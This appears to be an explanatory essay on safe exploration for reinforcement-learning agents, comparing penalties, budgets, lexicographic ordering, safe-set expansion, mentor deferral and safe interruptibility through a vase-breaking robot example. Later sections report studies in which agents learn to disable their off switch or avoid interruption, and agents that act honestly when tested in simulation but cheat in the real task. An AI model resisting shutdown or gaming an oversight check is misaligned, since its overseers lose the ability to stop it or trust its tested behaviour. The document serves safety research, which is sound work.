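An owner who tells a robot to explore without breaking anything has not said how much risk it may take. Suppose that searching a shelf earns the robot 1 unit of curiosity reward and carries a 10% chance of breaking a vase. In each episode the robot can search once or stand still, which carries no risk. The designer can turn the owner's wish into a penalty, a budget or a ranking. If the owner replaces each broken vase, 100 episodes go as follows:

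| Rule | Searches | Broken vases, on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum with a penalty of 5 per vase | 100 | 10 |
| Budget of 0.05 expected breakages per episode | 50 | 5 |
| Strict ordering with safety first | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, a search is worth $1-0.1\times5=0.5$, so the robot always searches. A penalty above 10 would stop it, but if the curiosity reward for a new shelf rose from 1 to 2, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

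### A budget for damage

A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and damage apart. The robot receives a reward $r$ and a separate cost $c$, such as 1 for each broken vase, and training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d .$$

The designer chooses the budget $d$. EIPO uses a constraint of this kind to protect task reward, whereas here it protects the vase.

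No fixed penalty reliably gives the same behaviour as the budget. The robot always searches if the penalty is below 10 and never searches if it is above 10. At exactly 10, both choices are equally good, so the robot has no reason to search exactly half the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that some constrained problems have a best policy that no weighted sum of the rewards can produce. Its method changes the penalty while the agent acts and gives the agent the current penalty as an input. In the vase example, the penalty would rise slightly after each search and fall by the same amount after each episode without one. The robot would search whenever the penalty was below 10, so it would search in about half of the episodes.

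### Safety strictly first

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on a ranked list of rewards. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Starting from the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies, each reward in turn narrows the choice:

$$\Pi_i=\Bigl\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}:\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\le\epsilon_i\Bigr\}.$$

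If $J_1$ measures safety, $J_2$ the task and $J_3$ curiosity, then the agent uses curiosity only to choose between policies that are equally good on safety and the task, apart from the small allowances $\epsilon_i$. The strict hierarchy of needs in the purpose framework has the same structure.

One version of the algorithm learns a separate value $Q_i(s,a)$ for each reward. In each state it keeps the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, then filters those by the next reward, and so on. Without any tolerance, a robot that had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a plate while clearing the table would stand still. But the tolerance also permits some risk. At $\tau=0.2$, searching the shelf would count as no worse than standing still, and the curiosity reward would determine the choice. Small allowances can also add up over many decisions, to as much as $\tau/(1-\gamma)$,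 which is equivalent to one broken vase when $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this version converges to a lexicographically best policy in worlds with finitely many states and actions. The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which a designer usually can't know in advance. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, so it keeps reaching for the vase while it learns not to, though less and less often. Skalse and colleagues say they guarantee a safe final policy but not safe learning.

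The researchers tested three lexicographic agents on three simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first task, balancing a pole on a cart that had to stay in a safe zone, all three learned fairly safe policies, and one also earned about as much reward as agents with no constraint. In the second, a grid with unsafe squares, that same agent was the safest but never earned any reward. In the third, driving through a busy junction, every agent had about as many collisions as a driver acting at random. The lexicographic agents still increased their reward, which the researchers describe as failing gracefully. That seems the wrong description for a safety limit, because the agents pursued their second priority while making no progress on the first.

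The main advantage over a budget is that the designer doesn't need to know how much safety is achievable. No policy can meet a budget that is set too low, and a budget set too high permits avoidable damage.

### Learning the risk without taking it

So far we have assumed that the robot knows the 10% risk, but a real robot would have to discover it. Before its first search, it may estimate that searching is as safe as standing still. Even if it strictly ranks safety above curiosity, the two options then tie on safety, so it follows its curiosity and searches. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 5%, it would need 59 searches in a row without a breakage. If the true risk is 10%, 59 searches would break about six vases.

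*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore requires every policy an agent uses while learning to be safe, not only the final one. The agent also can't rely on stopping just before an accident, because an arm already swinging towards the vase may be impossible to stop in time.

One solution is to start from behaviour that people already know is safe and expand from there. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, do this in a loop:

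1. The agent starts with a set of safe policies.
2. It learns a model that predicts what its actions will do and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It calculates each policy's cost under the worst model that still fits the data, and allows only policies that stay within the budget even then.
4. Among those, it follows the policy whose results it is most uncertain about.
5. The new data reduce its uncertainty, so more policies pass the test.

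After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to the task reward. The set of allowed policies may not include the best one at first, and curiosity helps by enlarging that set. The kitchen robot could practise stopping its arm beside an empty shelf until its model was precise enough to show that the arm can reach past a vase.

With high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode. The proof assumes that similar actions have similar results, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that the starting policies are safe. The exact method is too hard to compute for complex tasks, so the researchers used approximations for those.

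Two later papers address how agents can get stuck. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a new state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it safely and get back. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the allowed set always contains the policies the agent started with, so the agent has a safe option even if exploration ends.

### A cautious policy in reserve

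Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a single cautious policy and keep it in reserve. Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then hands over to the cautious policy. It goes ahead only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}c_k+\gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

If the check fails, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 0.05, the robot has no costs so far, and its estimate for searching the shelf is 0.1. The robot may not search, so this check is stricter than the budget alone, which allowed a search in half the episodes. But with $\gamma=0.99$, the same search passes after 69 steps, because discounting counts a vase broken then as half a vase. A designer who wants late breakages to count in full can use undiscounted costs over a fixed period, the approach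 taken by As and colleagues.

The cautious policy can come from a simulator. Wendl and colleagues assume a limit on how much the simulator may differ from reality and choose a policy that is safe anywhere within that limit. The agent then does its riskier experiments inside its learned model, with a curiosity bonus for uncertain outcomes. If it tries something that would fail the check, the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives only the reward the cautious policy would be expected to get from that point. It therefore learns to avoid failing the check whenever it can do better safely.

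The two groups reported these results:

| Test | Safety while learning | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues: simulated pendulum and cart with a pole | No costs at all | Lower than for versions without pessimism |
| As and colleagues: three camera-based tasks with rare rewards | One violation, in one task | Much better than without curiosity |
| Wendl and colleagues: five simulated tasks | Within budget in all five | As good as or better than other methods that stayed within budget |
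| Wendl and colleagues: a real remote-controlled race car, five runs | Within budget throughout | About twice the reward of the cautious policy |

Safety did not count during the camera-based agents' first 200,000 steps, which were under 5% of their data. An agent meant for a home would have to complete that period in a simulator or under supervision. An agent can stay within budget and still have accidents. In their simulations, Wendl and colleagues generally averaged the cost over 128 attempts, so single attempts could go over the budget. The race car test is good evidence that the method works on hardware, but the car had only three tyres to avoid, so it is weak evidence about a crowded kitchen.

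A robot can explore in simulation without breaking real vases, but the simulator has to represent the danger accurately. Suppose the true risk of a search is 10% and the simulator estimates it at 2%. Even if the designer allows for an error of five percentage points, the robot plans for a risk of at most 7%. If the simulated shelf has no vase on it, the simulation won't reveal the danger at all.

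Guarantees of this kind may also stop applying after enough updates. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-T\delta$, every policy its agent tries in $T$ updates stays within the limits. If $\delta$ is 0.00001, that probability is at least 99% for 1,000 updates, but the bound falls to zero by 100,000. A designer who knows $T$ can choose a smaller $\delta$, but an open-ended robot keeps updating indefinitely, so it has no fixed $T$.

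### Letting a mentor go first

A cost function covers only the harms that someone thought to include. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to avoid harms that nobody has described. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches $\beta$. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It also estimates what a human mentor would achieve by sampling a world model and a mentor model from its beliefs. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate exceeds its plan's worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case result is zero.

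Suppose nobody has ever reached onto the shelf. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly, except that all reward stops for ever after the first reach. No evidence counts against this model yet. If $\beta$ is high enough to include it, reaching has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes this event for the first time is at least

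$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability the agent gave that model at the start. If $w_E$ is 1 in 1,000, then $\beta=0.95$ guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.99999$.

The agent's results eventually match or exceed the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. However, these guarantees come with no timescale, and the agent needs far too much computation to run except with very simple sets of models. The protection also covers only events that have never happened before. Once the mentor has reached onto the shelf without an accident, the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing the same, even if the mentor was lucky.

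The larger drawback for an open-ended robot is that the theorem applies to harmful and harmless novelty alike. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would leave a new drawer shut until a human mentor had opened it. Because the robot leaves exploration to the mentor, it can't discover much that people haven't tried.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, such an agent either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in ordinary conditions, the rate of asking can fall towards zero as the agent's working life gets longer. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the goal is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, so a careless mentor would still be a poor safeguard.

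### Agents that do not learn to avoid being stopped

People may also have to stop a robot that is about to do something the limits don't cover. If they do this repeatedly during training, the robot may learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These shutdowns give the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

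Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, not as part of the task. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property, but Sarsa, another standard algorithm, does not. The two algorithms move the value of an action towards slightly different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

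Suppose a door leads to a room where the robot's best action is worth 10. Half the time, a person makes it stand still there instead, which is worth 2. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no immediate reward, Q-learning values going through the door at 9, because it uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, which gives an average of 5.4. If staying outside is worth 7, only the Sarsa robot learns to stay out. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even when the person makes the robot do something else.

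The proofs for these two algorithms again assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. The agent also has to keep exploring, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following or about another one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that it depends on the quantity the algorithm optimises. In a grid where agents could disable their off switch, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa did not disable it, even though the modified Sarsa learns about its own policy. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method that maximises total reward directly both disabled it.

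The drawback of ignoring interruptions is that an agent can also ignore other losses of control. In another grid, agents could drink whisky that made their later actions partly random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored the resulting loss of control.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a way to hide interruptions from an agent. Without this method, an agent that people interrupted during training learned to go out of its way to disable the interrupt button. When pressing the button instead switched the agent to a simulated world where it kept working and earning reward, it learned to stay where it was.

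### Does losing a curiosity reward change this?

Interruptions that cut off a fixed curiosity bonus don't affect what Q-learning learns, because it ignores the lost bonus just as it ignores lost task reward. But most bonuses change with experience, and the proofs don't cover that. Suppose people turn the robot back from the study on nine of every ten attempts. After 100 attempts, it has been inside only ten times, so a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits, is still 0.32. Without interruptions, it would be 0.10. The higher bonus will keep the robot trying to get in, even though it hasn't learned to resist being stopped.

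Rewarding a robot for empowerment, meaning its ability to influence its future, is more dangerous because the reward can fall wherever people can restrict the robot. With Q-learning, interruptions don't change which actions the robot learns to prefer, but this loss of reward does, so the robot can still learn to disable the switch used to interrupt it.

How the designer records an interruption also affects whether an agent learns to avoid it. Curious agents avoid losing a game when losing would return them to its familiar opening, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites this as some evidence that advanced AI may resist being shut down. A robot that people stop and return to its charger has a similar incentive to avoid being stopped if its training treats the return as an ordinary event. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted experience to solve this problem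 is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

### Who sets the limit, and can the agent move it?

People set the limit under every rule, but the agent can often affect how well it works:

| Rule | Who sets the limit | How the agent could weaken it | Cost in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The designer, through the penalty | By finding a curiosity reward that exceeds the penalty | Little, but it permits the most damage |
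| Budget | The designer, through the cost and the budget | By causing damage that its sensors miss | Some exploration |
| Strict ordering | The designer, through the ranking and the tolerance | By causing damage that its sensors miss | Everything that adds risk beyond the tolerance |
| Expanding safe set | The designer, through the budget and the starting policies | By expanding the set on the basis of a wrong model | A slower start and sometimes a lower reward |
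| Mentor | The mentor by example, and the designer through $\beta$ | By copying a risk that the mentor took once | Most discoveries that people haven't made first |
| Interruption | The operator, case by case | By avoiding or disabling the switch, under some algorithms | The experience it would have gained |

Missed damage is a practical concern because, in their experiments, Wendl and colleagues had the agent learn the cost function from data as well. A robot that learned from camera images which outcomes count as damage might overlook a vase that fell behind the shelf.

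An agent can also learn to pass a check without respecting the limit behind it. Langlois and Everitt had a supervisor test each agent's policy in simulation and stop the real task if the agent cheated there. In all 100 runs, agents trained with an evolutionary method learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Q-learning agents cheated in both, so the supervisor caught them. Good behaviour in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that an agent will respect a limit if training rewards it for passing the test.

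*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. An external switch works regardless of what the agent has learned, but some effects, such as a broken vase, can't be reversed, so someone has to use the switch before they happen.
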